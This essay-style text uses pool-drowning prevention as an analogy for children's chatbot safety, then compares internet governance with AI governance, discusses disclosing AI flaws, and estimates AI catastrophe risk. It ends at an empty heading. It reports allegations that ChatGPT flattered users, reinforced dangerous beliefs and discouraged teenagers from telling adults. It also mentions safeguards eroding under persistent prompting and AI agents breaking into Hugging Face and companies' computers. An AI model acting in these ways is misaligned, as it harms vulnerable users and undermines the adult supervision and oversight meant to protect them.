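| Formal swimming lessons, ages 1 to 4 | 88 percent lower | 3 to 99 percent lower |
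| Formal swimming lessons, ages 5 to 19 | 64 percent lower | 91 percent lower to 51 percent higher |

None of these studies was a randomised trial. Parents who build fences or pay for lessons may also watch their children more closely, which may account for some of the benefit. Among the victims aged 5 to 19 in Brenner's study, 48 percent could swim at least 50 feet, so being able to swim doesn't guarantee safety. It may still help, since good swimmers probably spend more time in the water.

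Later research has not settled whether swimming lessons prevent drowning. Criel, Severijns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 33 studies in *Basic swimming or water safety skills training for drowning prevention in children*, and none of the 12 they had added since 2019 measured deaths. They found low-certainty evidence that lessons protect children under five and no clear benefit for those aged 5 to 14. Their best evidence came from SwimSafe, a programme in rural Bangladesh that taught swimming, water safety and rescue to children from the age of four. It probably reduced drowning deaths, at about $3,009 per death averted.

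Swimming lessons make particular sense in a place like rural Bangladesh, where many homes are near open water and families may have neither safe infrastructure nor an adult free to watch. A back-garden pool, by contrast, has an edge that its owner can fence. According to *Improving Pool Fencing Legislation in Queensland, Australia*, the injury researcher William Haddon favoured measures that need no continuing human effort, and a fence with a self-closing gate needs almost none. In the 1970s, seven children a year drowned in home pools in Brisbane alone. In 2015–16, nine drowned in home pools in all of Australia, although fences may not explain the whole improvement.

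Teaching a toddler to swim probably shouldn't be the top priority near a home pool, but it may be near a river. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) recommends close supervision, life jackets and swimming lessons from the first birthday, and calls fencing requirements and similar laws "proven tools".

Swimming lessons can also create the false sense of security that Thornburgh warned about. *Are parents just treading water* (Morrongiello, Sandomierski and colleagues, 2013) followed parents whose children, aged two to five, were taking ten weekly lessons. The parents underestimated how much supervision their children needed, and thought that from about the age of six a child could avoid drowning without help. The study found no change in these beliefs as the lessons went on. But a later study of 387 parents, summarised in *Using ERIC to Assess Implementation Science in Drowning Prevention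 Interventions*, found that parents' confidence rose during the course, and that confident parents saw less need to supervise. In a survey, *Caregiver water safety knowledge and views of toddler water competency*, 36 percent of caregivers agreed that toddlers do not need to be watched as closely in a pool once they have had lessons.

Brenner's study found no sign that swimming lessons raise the risk of drowning, so even if parents supervise less closely, the lessons seem to make up for it. Still, one safeguard can weaken another, so adding up the protection each provides on its own can overstate the total.

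The committee argued for education because filters let some material through, websites move abroad and teenagers have friends with computers. The pool analogy only illustrated that argument, so the conclusion could be right even though the analogy is doubtful.

### Pools, oceans and age limits

Julie Inman Grant, who heads Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, often compares the internet to water. The Star (2026) reports that in June 2024 she used the comparison to argue against banning children from social media. "We do not fence the ocean", she said, but we do create protected places to swim.

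Since December 2025 she has been enforcing a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, and she still uses the ocean as an analogy. In an interview with The Public's Radio, she said that Australia made owners fence their pools after a series of drownings, but that fencing the sea would be futile, so it has lifeguards, shark nets and flags that mark where to swim. She warned of the "algorithmic rip", a reference to the rip currents that drag swimmers out to sea. She also said she preferred to call the law a restriction rather than a total ban.

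She may have had good reasons to support the age limit, but the ocean comparison cannot have been one of them, since it had worked equally well as an argument against the limit. The choice depends on whether anybody can control who gets in, and the comparison leaves that out. Unlike the ocean, a social media platform has an owner who decides who may open an account, so in that respect it is more like a pool.

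Age checks on social media are much harder to build than a pool gate. The gate needs a latch that toddlers can't reach, but a platform has to judge the age of millions of strangers who may be lying. In March 2026, eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age compliance report* described significant concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and Inman Grant announced a move from monitoring to enforcement.

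In June 2026, the British government confirmed similar plans to stop social media platforms from offering their services to under-16s, probably from spring 2027. In *Beyond a ban*, written for the charity Save the Children, Demarco (2026) accepts that this might reduce some children's exposure to harm. But children could give a false age, borrow an adult's account or move to private messaging and gaming, where parents and schools would see less. A ban also wouldn't teach them to recognise manipulation or respond to sexual pressure. The plan concerns social media, so Demarco lists safeguards for AI companions, the chatbots that people use as friends or partners, among the further measures children need.

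An age limit for chatbots is possible. In late 2025 Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, announced that it would end open-ended conversations for teenagers. J. B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen, interviewed for *Making AI Chatbots Safer* in Issues in Science and Technology, wants a general rule of this kind because, he argues, teenagers need these years to learn how to get on with people. The drawback is easier to see with a general-purpose assistant. In the Google-commissioned survey of more than 6,000 British teenagers that Demarco cites, 65 percent used AI for learning more than once a week. A fence around such assistants would block that use too, much as the filters of 2002 blocked harmless pages.

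### Safeguards around a chatbot

Schools and colleges already use several layers of protection. In June 2026 Jisc, which supports digital technology in British education, described three of them in *AI and safeguarding*. The first is inside the AI product, whose developers train the model to refuse certain requests, give it standing instructions, and filter what goes in and comes out. The second is the college's technical controls, such as managed accounts, web filters and monitoring software. The third surrounds both and consists of policies, training and staff who know what to do when something goes wrong.

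These layers have familiar faults. When a Jisc writer asked Google's Gemini how to replace a soldered-in battery, it began to explain, then deleted the answer as dangerous. Web filters have become less useful because they block known sites, while a chatbot can write something harmful on the spot. Only monitoring software on a college-managed device can capture what a student types into a chatbot, and it may record keystrokes and screenshots. Jisc thinks such deep monitoring needs a specific justification and should not be the default.

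None of it works on a student's own phone over mobile data. Jisc says that no product on the market can change this, and that only policy, culture and education reach such a student. The committee in 2002 worried about the computer at a friend's house for the same reason, and students now carry that kind of access on their phones. In some places education is the only layer of protection, so it may be essential even if it isn't the strongest.

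The lawsuits over chatbots focus more on the product than on the child. Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, early in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action over an AI chatbot and notes that it targets the product's human-like design. Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts.

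Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports the eight states' claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users trust it. The states say this leads it to reinforce dangerous beliefs and encourage users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, changes to how ChatGPT deals with young people, and the profits OpenAI made from people who were harmed. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. In a statement quoted in Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety*, OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving protections such as parental controls and break reminders. It had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, so some of the complaints may describe an older product.

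### What a pool doesn't do

People who use the pool analogy want to apply its lesson that teaching the child matters more than any barrier. If that is true of swimming, it is because water behaves in much the same way everywhere. A child who learns to float in one pool can float in another years later, because water doesn't change in ways that make the skill less useful.

Unlike a swimming pool, a chatbot can talk a child out of a safety lesson. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. If that is true, ChatGPT undermined the kind of supervision that drowning experts recommend.

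Unlike a pool, which is equally deep for everyone, a companion chatbot can also adapt to the child, because it remembers earlier conversations and adjusts its replies. Branch describes lonely teenagers who come to confide mainly in a chatbot. The children who most need protection may therefore get the most persuasive version of the product.

The owner of a home pool earns nothing when a child stays in for another hour, but Branch argues that chatbot companies gain from long conversations, because they can use the data to make money or train new models, and that they design their products accordingly. He also says that safeguards give way when a user keeps pressing on a subject such as suicide, because the model learns that the user likes to discuss it. That explanation is speculative. A model might drift towards a user's subject simply because it continues the conversation, whatever its maker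 wants. In either case, longer conversations would be more dangerous, and a company that profits from them has less reason to cut them short.

Finally, a chatbot can change after the lesson. People used to learn that bad spelling and grammar were signs of a fraudulent email. Jisc says AI now writes scam messages without those errors, so anyone still relying on that advice may be worse off than someone who never heard it. The teachers have to keep learning too. A swimming instructor can swim, but a quarter of older teenagers in the survey Demarco cites worried that their parents couldn't recognise AI-made or false information.

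Another limit of the pool comparison is that it covers only the harm people suffer through their own use of AI, since drowning happens to the person in the water. Jisc describes apps that turn an ordinary photograph of a pupil into a fake nude, which classmates can use for bullying. The victim may never have opened the app, so no lesson in using AI safely would have protected her, although teaching her classmates that making such images is a crime might have. Similarly, the targets of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not using those agents.

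AI has some safety advantages over a pool. Water can't detect that a swimmer is in trouble, but a chatbot can direct a suicidal teenager to help, and ChatGPT's parental controls can alert a parent. A company can also change its product for every user at once, while a pool owner can change only their own pool. These differences make it more reasonable to ask for a safer product than to leave the whole job to parents and teachers.

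### Changing the water

In *Beyond Safety*, written at the Oxford Internet Institute, Yuria (2025) argues that discussions of children's safety wrongly accept a hostile environment and then look for ways to protect children inside it. Age limits treat the internet like a bar, which is meant for adults, but Yuria thinks it is more like a bad neighbourhood. One could give the children there alarms and escorts, or forbid them to go out, but it would be better to ask why the neighbourhood is dangerous and rebuild it. Adults would benefit too, because they also fall for manipulation and conspiracy theories.

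This fits chatbots better than the internet as a whole, because a single company decides how its chatbot answers a 14-year-old, whereas a neighbourhood has thousands of owners. It also fits the evidence on pools, where the most precise results are for a change to the surroundings. But Yuria is vague about how the rebuilding would happen, beyond investment, financial incentives and reform. A company that earns money from long conversations won't redesign its chatbot to discourage them just because someone has reframed the problem. The state lawsuits are one attempt to put pressure on such companies.

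Demarco agrees that companies should change harmful features, and wants much stronger rules to make them do so. But he argues that some risk will remain under even the best regulation, and that children will still need adults who can talk to them calmly about what they see. Redesigning the leading chatbots also doesn't protect a child who finds a badly designed one elsewhere.

The most useful skill may be telling an adult when something goes wrong, because it doesn't depend on how the technology works. More than 80 percent of the 13- to 15-year-olds in Demarco's survey said they would turn to their parents about problems such as cyberbullying. But the adult must not respond by taking the phone away, which Demarco says is one reason children keep quiet. Arizona accuses ChatGPT of discouraging children from telling adults. A company that wanted to make its chatbot safer for teenagers could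 start by ensuring that it never advises them to keep secrets from their caregivers, except when the danger is at home.

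## Does the way the internet was governed offer a model for AI?

The internet is an encouraging precedent for people who want rules for AI. Engineers in competing companies and countries agreed on how to connect their machines, and the network grew to billions of users without a world authority running it. Some people want AI to be governed the same way, through many small institutions, open standards and voluntary cooperation. Others see a warning in the internet's later years, when social media companies became very large before lawmakers had decided what to do about them.

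### Who runs the internet?

No single organization runs the whole internet. Most of its technical rules come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers who write protocols, which are shared formats for exchanging data. Using these protocols is voluntary. Anyone can join an IETF working group, and governments have no reserved seats. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) explains that the chairs decide when a group has reached "rough consensus", often by asking people to hum.

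This loose process beat Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of network standards that national delegations negotiated in the 1980s with backing from the European Community, IBM and others. The delegations wrote the specifications before anyone had built working versions, while the IETF wanted working software first. The OSI standards became so complicated that it was hard to make different products work together. By the early 1990s, many of the OSI committees were working by email over the internet, the network they were trying to replace.

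Machines and websites also need unique addresses. Regional registries assign numerical addresses, and since 1998 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has coordinated domain names with the participation of governments, companies, civil society groups and engineers. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) presents ICANN as a success and notes that its community strengthened its accountability rules when the US government stopped overseeing it. But *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) objects that ICANN deals with an "exceptionally narrow and easily defined category of disputes". Those disputes are over domain names that only one party can own, while disputes about AI are seldom so clearly defined.

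National law also applies to the internet. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that the IETF once refused a US government request to change its protocols to make lawful access to communications easier. The government still gained some control over the internet through the physical equipment that carries it. Companies set their own rules about what users may post, and Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields them from most lawsuits over those posts.

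When somebody attacks a network, computer emergency response teams share warnings and help the victims. In 2015 a UN group of experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for governments, including one against attacking these teams. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that the group first met in 2004, and argues that AI changes too fast for such a slow process.

### Why it worked with nobody in charge

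The IETF could leave adoption of its standards voluntary because everyone wanted to connect. A network is more useful when it reaches other networks, so a company that ignored the common protocol mostly hurt itself. At a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, William Drake described an older case of the same incentive, in which governments with very different views agreed on who could use which radio frequencies because their signals would otherwise have interfered with each other. According to Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), Drake doubted that anyone had yet shown which parts of AI absolutely require such coordination.

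The internet's early failures were also small enough to survive, and engineers learned from them. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled more than 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of all those online. But few people depended on the internet then, and the owners could clean their machines and start again.

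They were much slower to repair the weaknesses that such attacks revealed. Engineers had designed the early protocols on the assumption that users could trust each other. The first standard for web traffic, published in 1996, did not include encryption. Engineers had standardised an encrypted version by 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default. Engineers introduced a system for authenticating the internet's directory of names in 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, the technology worked in both cases, but early adopters took on the burden and gained little until others followed. Encryption spread across the web after a free service began issuing the certificates that websites need, browsers began warning people about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on all federal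 websites.

Voluntary adoption worked well for connecting networks and badly for securing them. Most AI safety measures resemble internet security upgrades. A company that delays a model for three months of testing bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Anyone who proposes voluntary standards for AI safety, modeled on the internet's, has to explain why companies would adopt them faster than websites adopted encryption.

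### When does the internet model fit?

Vermeer, of the American research organisation RAND, compared generative AI with four technologies that became hard to govern after the Second World War. The criteria included whether a technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications.

| Criterion | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
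| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer's "No" for the internet's security risks refers to the internet's origins, when its designers thought about privacy and information security but saw no obvious threat to human life or national security. People have worried about such threats from AI since its beginnings. The "No" would be odd if it also covered the Morris worm and later security problems.

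The four histories had different outcomes. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, partly because governments could monitor uranium, plutonium and test explosions. Vermeer treats encryption as a warning. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption until the late 1990s, but determined foreigners got it anyway, and American companies lost sales. The restrictions also led engineers to build deliberately weak "export-grade" options into their standards, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes caused by this practice.

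Genetic engineers set their own limits at first. In the early 1970s they paused certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and everybody observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to agree on how to resume safely. Decades later, scientists agreed less about editing human embryos, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, whose creation violated Chinese regulations.

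Vermeer concludes that the right model depends on how AI turns out. If AI is seriously dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, controls like those on nuclear technology may suit it. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, the approach scientists took at Asilomar is more promising than export controls. The internet model fits if AI poses minimal risks to human safety and to governments. In that case, governments could pay for neglected research, protect privacy, and leave most of the rest to private groups that work by consensus.

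This scheme helps by turning a vague argument about governance into a more definite one about risk. In 2024 Vermeer thought that scenarios of AI catastrophe were less detailed and rigorous than those for nuclear war. Since then AI agents have broken into real companies' computers, so "minimal risks" no longer describes the leading systems, though it may still describe a program that sorts photographs.

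A single AI system can move from one of these scenarios to another. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, which inspectors could find. But the finished model is a file, and once somebody steals or publishes it, others can easily copy it. Controls on equipment would then come too late for that model, although they might still slow the training of the next one.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, most analyses of proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stress the model's limits, citing factors such as the speed of AI development and the prominence of private companies. AI may instead end up with a patchwork of overlapping institutions, which would look much like internet governance even if no one had chosen the internet as a model.

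### Would the companies come to the table?

Vint Cerf, who helped to design the internet's basic protocols and works at Google, had already called the internet and AI two different beasts. At the 2025 session, the co-chair Luca Belli quoted the phrase and explained that the internet's architecture is open and decentralised, while a handful of companies control the leading AI models and reveal little about how they made them. Cerf replied in part that millions of users adapt the models to their own needs through the questions they ask. People do use AI this way, but the company that controls a model can still change or withdraw it at any time.

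Cerf proposed regulating AI products according to the risk to their users and making providers liable for harm. A system that recommends medical treatment would face stricter requirements than most, and its provider would have to show that it had taken widely accepted precautions. Good protocols for AI agents would also help by making clear which agent was responsible for what.

None of this requires the companies to volunteer. Alejandro Pisanty, another participant, asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would agree to limit themselves, sit down with their own customers and competitors, and pay to do so. Drake did not expect American and Chinese AI companies to join an "AI engineering task force" and hum their support for shared standards.

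Pisanty's account of the domain name system suggests one reason they might. Companies in that business feared that the US government would impose strong competition rules, and this finally led them to negotiate with engineers and civil society. If Pisanty is right, the internet's voluntary cooperation depended partly on the threat of government regulation.

For AI, that threat is weak in the United States, at least at the federal level. In autumn 2026 the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council. Days later, AI companies still promised at the White House to monitor their models internally and accept outside auditors, according to The Indian Express. President Trump called the promises "morally binding", but the companies can abandon them without breaking any law.

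### Does AI have a common purpose?

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The United States and China attended but were reluctant to make collective commitments. Konstantinos Komaitis, who worked on policy at the non-profit Internet Society for almost a decade, came away disappointed. Komaitis (2026) writes in *The Internet Had a North Star* that democracies and autocracies have always fought over censorship and surveillance online, but they all wanted their networks to connect. Governments have no such shared aim for AI, which they treat variously as a source of growth, a scientific tool, a weapon and a commercial product.

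Countries have a harder time cooperating to avoid an AI catastrophe than to connect their networks, even though avoiding catastrophe seems an obvious common purpose and more than 30 countries called that September for stronger controls on the most advanced AI. A country that ignores a safety agreement may gain an advantage for years before anything goes wrong, whereas refusing to connect immediately cuts it off from everyone else's network.

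The internet also had less of a common purpose than it may seem. *Five AIMS* (Hall, O'Hara and Noro, 2025) applies to AI an earlier account of four "internets", each with its own idea of what governance is for. *Five AI management strategies* (O'Hara and Hall, Atlantic Council) lists the open internet, which values free exchange; the "bourgeois" internet, which protects rights and civility through regulation; the "paternal" internet, which forbids certain outcomes; and the commercial internet, which leaves problems to the market. Hackers supply a fifth approach, which depends on the other four and undermines them. Each approach has a counterpart in AI policy, and a government can combine several.

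These approaches can coexist online because a country that censors its own network mostly affects the people who live there. Countries could also take different approaches to AI in matters such as copyright or privacy. This works less well for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the victims may live under a different government from the one that allowed the model's release.

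O'Hara and Hall suggest that regulators first ask whether AI causes the problem, which kind of AI does, and which part of the system to regulate, such as the training data, the model or the application. Disinformation, for example, existed long before AI, so rules aimed only at AI won't get rid of it. These are good questions even for readers who disagree with O'Hara and Hall that existential threats are speculative.

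### What could be reused?

The case for reusing internet institutions is stronger for particular jobs. Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026), in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, recommend building on the Internet Governance Forum, which already has national and regional branches and whose mandate the UN made permanent in 2025. They credit the UN's internet process with including groups that governments usually leave out, and with avoiding a global treaty or a takeover of technical standards. They also admit that critics have long complained that the process achieves little. A discussion forum can spread knowledge and build trust, but it can't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

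Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, makes the more ambitious proposal of building expertise from the bottom up in many connected institutions, as the internet did with its standards bodies and registries. He proposes this because governments now depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. He also thinks a new global institution "deserves more thought". His proposal is compatible with his complaint about the missing common purpose, because testing laboratories in Nairobi and Oslo can both check a company's claims without agreeing on what AI is for. They would still need the company to give them access, and somebody with legal authority might have to require it.

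The closest match between the two fields is in protocols for AI agents. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets agents use outside tools such as email or databases. AI companies want their agents to work with as many tools as possible, so here they do share the aim of the early internet's builders, who wanted to connect their systems. About 15 months later MCP had more than 70,000 servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. The internet took around two decades to reach a comparable number of connected machines.

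The Model Context Protocol (MCP) may repeat the internet's security problems. In April 2026, OX Security disclosed that an MCP feature could let an attacker run commands on a user's computer by tampering with a settings file. Anthropic replied that MCP's design relies on those settings being trustworthy, and that developers who build on it must protect them. One proposed fix would have broken startup for every existing server that uses the feature. As with the web, fixing the protocol becomes harder as more people use it.

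Control of MCP is also far more concentrated than control of the IETF. MCP belongs to a foundation in which eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, hold nearly all the seats on the governing board. Two people have final authority over the protocol itself, in principle for life. At the IETF, ten randomly chosen contributors choose people for most of the leadership posts. The IETF is less open than its rules imply, since companies pay staff to take part full-time, but outsiders can still start the process of removing a leader with a petition from 20 eligible participants.

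Bucknall and colleagues concede that concentration might help with security, because a few leaders could impose a fix that thousands of volunteers would argue about for years. This seems right, and the early internet lacked this advantage. But the leaders have to want a fix, and they work for companies that may prefer fast growth. Measures like those that spread encryption across the web could encourage them to adopt one. Somebody could offer free tools for checking servers, standard software could warn users about unchecked servers, and governments could refuse to buy unchecked ones.

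### Social media as a warning

Andrew Campling, who also spoke at the 2025 session, said he would start with social media rather than internet governance. In social media, he said, a few dominant companies take little interest in cooperation unless it profits them. He thought such companies could easily drag out a consensus process until its results were irrelevant. He preferred a legal duty of care towards users, together with the precautionary principle, under which people hold back when a harm is plausible but unproven.

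Supporters of early regulation often say that lawmakers waited too long with social media. Michael Frank's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* (CSIS, 2023) shows how political agreement can be lost during the wait. In 2015, about three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans in the United States thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. The parties moved apart after the 2016 election, and by 2021 they wanted opposite changes to Section 230. Democrats' proposals would probably lead companies to remove more content, while Republicans wanted them to remove less. Frank expects AI legislation to fail in the same way if it turns into a fight about speech.

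Delay also left the law on software liability unclear. Frank cites two legal scholars who found no case of a court treating a failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel and not the company. The lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers may settle some of these questions, years after the products reached the public.

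Vermeer describes the general problem as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change only while it is new, before anyone knows what harm it will do. Social media became hard to change partly because people can't easily leave a platform where all their friends are. Switching chatbots is much easier, so the warning about delay applies less to chatbots than to protocols like MCP, which become more useful and harder to replace as more people adopt them.

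Early rules can go wrong too, as the 1990s rules that weakened encryption did. Section 230 was also an early rule, which Congress wrote before today's social media companies existed and never settled how to update for them. So the history of social media supports acting early only if lawmakers also plan to revise their rules.

Frank also warns about voluntary reporting. Many American companies signed up to a government programme for sharing information about cyber threats, but few shared anything useful, since a company that admits to a problem risks damage to its reputation and perhaps a penalty. Reporting works better among airlines, which send incident reports to Mitre, a non-profit research organisation that circulates them anonymously. An AI company might also be more willing to admit a near miss anonymously, though anonymity is difficult when only a few companies build the most advanced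 models.

### Should researchers publish AI dangers as they publish software flaws?

Some AI researchers want to adopt a well-tested practice from computer security. People who find a flaw in a program usually tell the maker, wait for a fix, and then publish the details. Publication puts pressure on slow companies and teaches other programmers what to avoid.

The question became urgent for AI in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, but at first held back the full version for fear of misuse. Other researchers released Grover, which could write fake news, arguing that it was also very good at detecting its own articles. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that AI researchers had taken their conclusions from computer security without checking whether the same conditions held.

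Publishing a discovery can help both attackers and defenders. It helps attackers less if they would soon have discovered the same thing anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders more if a good defence exists and they can put it in place. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because a patch can be quick to write, remove the flaw completely, and reach millions of computers through an automatic update.

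A fake news detector is a much weaker remedy than a software patch. It misses some articles and wrongly flags others, and it helps only if websites run it and readers pay attention to the result. Nobody can remove readers' susceptibility to fake news the way a patch removes a software flaw, so attackers can keep using the published research.

Flaws in AI systems themselves fall somewhere in between. If a researcher finds a phrase that makes a chatbot ignore its safety training, the company can change the model for all its users at once, which is faster than most software updates. But many such flaws have no reliable fix yet, so the company may block one phrase while many similar ones still work. And if people download the model and run it themselves, the company can't update the copies they already have. The security habit therefore suits a flaw in a company-run chatbot better than the same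 flaw in a downloadable model.

A harder case arose in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so no patch can remove them. Newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, can replace the flawed cryptography, but everyone has to switch. The companies told the US government first, then the public, and are keeping their methods secret. They expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

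Shevlane and Dafoe's questions help explain this compromise. Announcing that the weaknesses exist gives defenders a reason to hurry, while withholding the method means attackers have to work it out themselves. But the secrecy helps only until somebody else makes the same discovery, which may not take long, since the two companies found their weaknesses separately. Judging by how slowly web encryption spread, many smaller organisations will probably take longer to switch than OpenAI and Anthropic.

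## Can AI risk be estimated as earthquake and flood risk are?

Vermeer's advice on governing AI depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. Such figures exist for floods and earthquakes. Engineers use them to decide how high to build levees, and insurers use them to set premiums. Several research groups are now trying to produce similar figures for AI.

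### Where disaster figures come from

Analysts split the risk of a natural disaster into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the flood or earthquake, described by its strength and frequency. Exposure is whatever lies in its path, and vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages it. Suppose a flood of a certain size has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, a thousand houses worth $300,000 each stand on the flood plain, and the flood would destroy a fifth of their value. The expected loss is 0.01 × $300 million × 0.2, or $600,000 a year. The total flood risk is the sum of the expected losses from floods of every size. A strong earthquake in an empty desert poses little risk because almost nothing is exposed to it.

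Engineers call a flood with a 1 percent annual chance a "100-year flood", and 100 years is its *return period*. The name misleads people into expecting one flood per century. The chance of avoiding such a flood is 0.99 in one year and 0.99^30, or about 0.74, over 30 years, so someone with a 30-year mortgage on the flood plain has a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one.

Few rivers have centuries of measurements, so hydrologists fit a curve to the highest water level of each year and extend it to rarer floods. Seismologists can also estimate how often large earthquakes occur from the number of small ones, using the Gutenberg–Richter relation, log₁₀ N = a − bM. N is the number of earthquakes per year of at least magnitude M, a measures how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. When b is 1, earthquakes are ten times rarer for each one-point increase in magnitude. A region with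 100 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more should have about ten a year of magnitude 5 or more, one a year of magnitude 6 or more, and one a decade of magnitude 7 or more. The relation breaks down at the highest magnitudes because a fault's length limits how large its earthquakes can be.

Insurers combine all this in *catastrophe models*, which simulate many thousands of years of storms or earthquakes that fit the historical pattern. For each event, the model estimates the wind or shaking at every insured address, applies a damage curve for the type of building there, and totals the claims. The insurer can then read off, for example, the loss it should expect to exceed once in 200 years.

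The methods used to estimate earthquake and flood risk need a long record of a process that stays roughly the same. Even 50 years is short, because a record of that length has about a 60 percent chance of containing no 100-year flood. And if a warming climate brings heavier rain, or a city paves over the fields upstream, the old measurements are no longer a reliable guide to how often the river will flood.

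### What survival says about extinction

Human extinction has no past cases from which to calculate a rate, but Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's long survival to estimate an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes combined, including causes nobody has thought of.

If extinction has a constant rate μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if the rate were high. The chance of surviving that long is one in ten when e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1. This gives μ = ln 10 / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year, so the true rate is probably lower. If we rule out only rates that make the chance of survival less than one in a million, the limit rises to 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the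 genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the one-in-ten limit to 1 in 870,000.

Only survivors can do this calculation, so it could understate the risk if extinction is common and we are a lucky exception. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by supposing that a species must first take some further step, such as inventing writing, before it can study its own past. If extinction were common, most of the few species that took the step in time would have taken it early, and they would look back on a short history. Our long history therefore suggests that extinction is not so common. In the simplest version of the model, correcting for survivorship changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

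The argument fails if the step always takes close to 200,000 years, because then every species able to ask the question would have a long history, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Other evidence fits their limits. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth only about once every six million years. The most severe volcanic eruption of the last two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

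But the limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk that year was more than four times the 1-in-14,000 limit. Stone Age people survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease but never faced nuclear weapons or AI, so their survival is no evidence that either is safe.

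### Four years of advanced AI

No AI catastrophe has occurred in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. If the annual chance of one is a constant p, the chance of four years without one is (1 − p)^4. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.53. So at 95 percent confidence, the record rules out only annual rates above 53 percent. By the same standard, 200,000 years of human survival rule out natural extinction rates above about 1 in 67,000 a year.

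The 53 percent is an upper limit on the annual risk, not an estimate of it. Four quiet years would be unsurprising whether the annual risk was one in a million or one in ten. They do count against the most extreme pessimism, because a run this long would have only a 6 percent chance if the annual risk were 50 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 percent a year would take about 300 quiet years.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, which is hard to believe. AI systems have gone from chatbots that could write an essay in 2022 to agents that have broken into companies' computers in 2026. Safeguards have changed too, so the risk could have risen or fallen. If only the past year's systems resemble next year's, the relevant record is one year long and the limit is 95 percent.

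Seismologists can learn about large earthquakes from small ones because both have the same mechanism, rock slipping along a fault. Researchers could perhaps learn about some large AI disasters in the same way. Fraud and cyberattacks may be suitable cases, since they come in all sizes, and a careful count of small losses might help researchers estimate large ones. But a chatbot inventing a restaurant's opening hours is a different kind of event from a chatbot helping somebody design a virus, so counting the first would teach researchers little about the second. The attack on Hugging Face looks more like a small version of something worse, but a handful of such incidents is far too few to show how quickly they become rarer as they get larger.

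### When the danger depends on the defences

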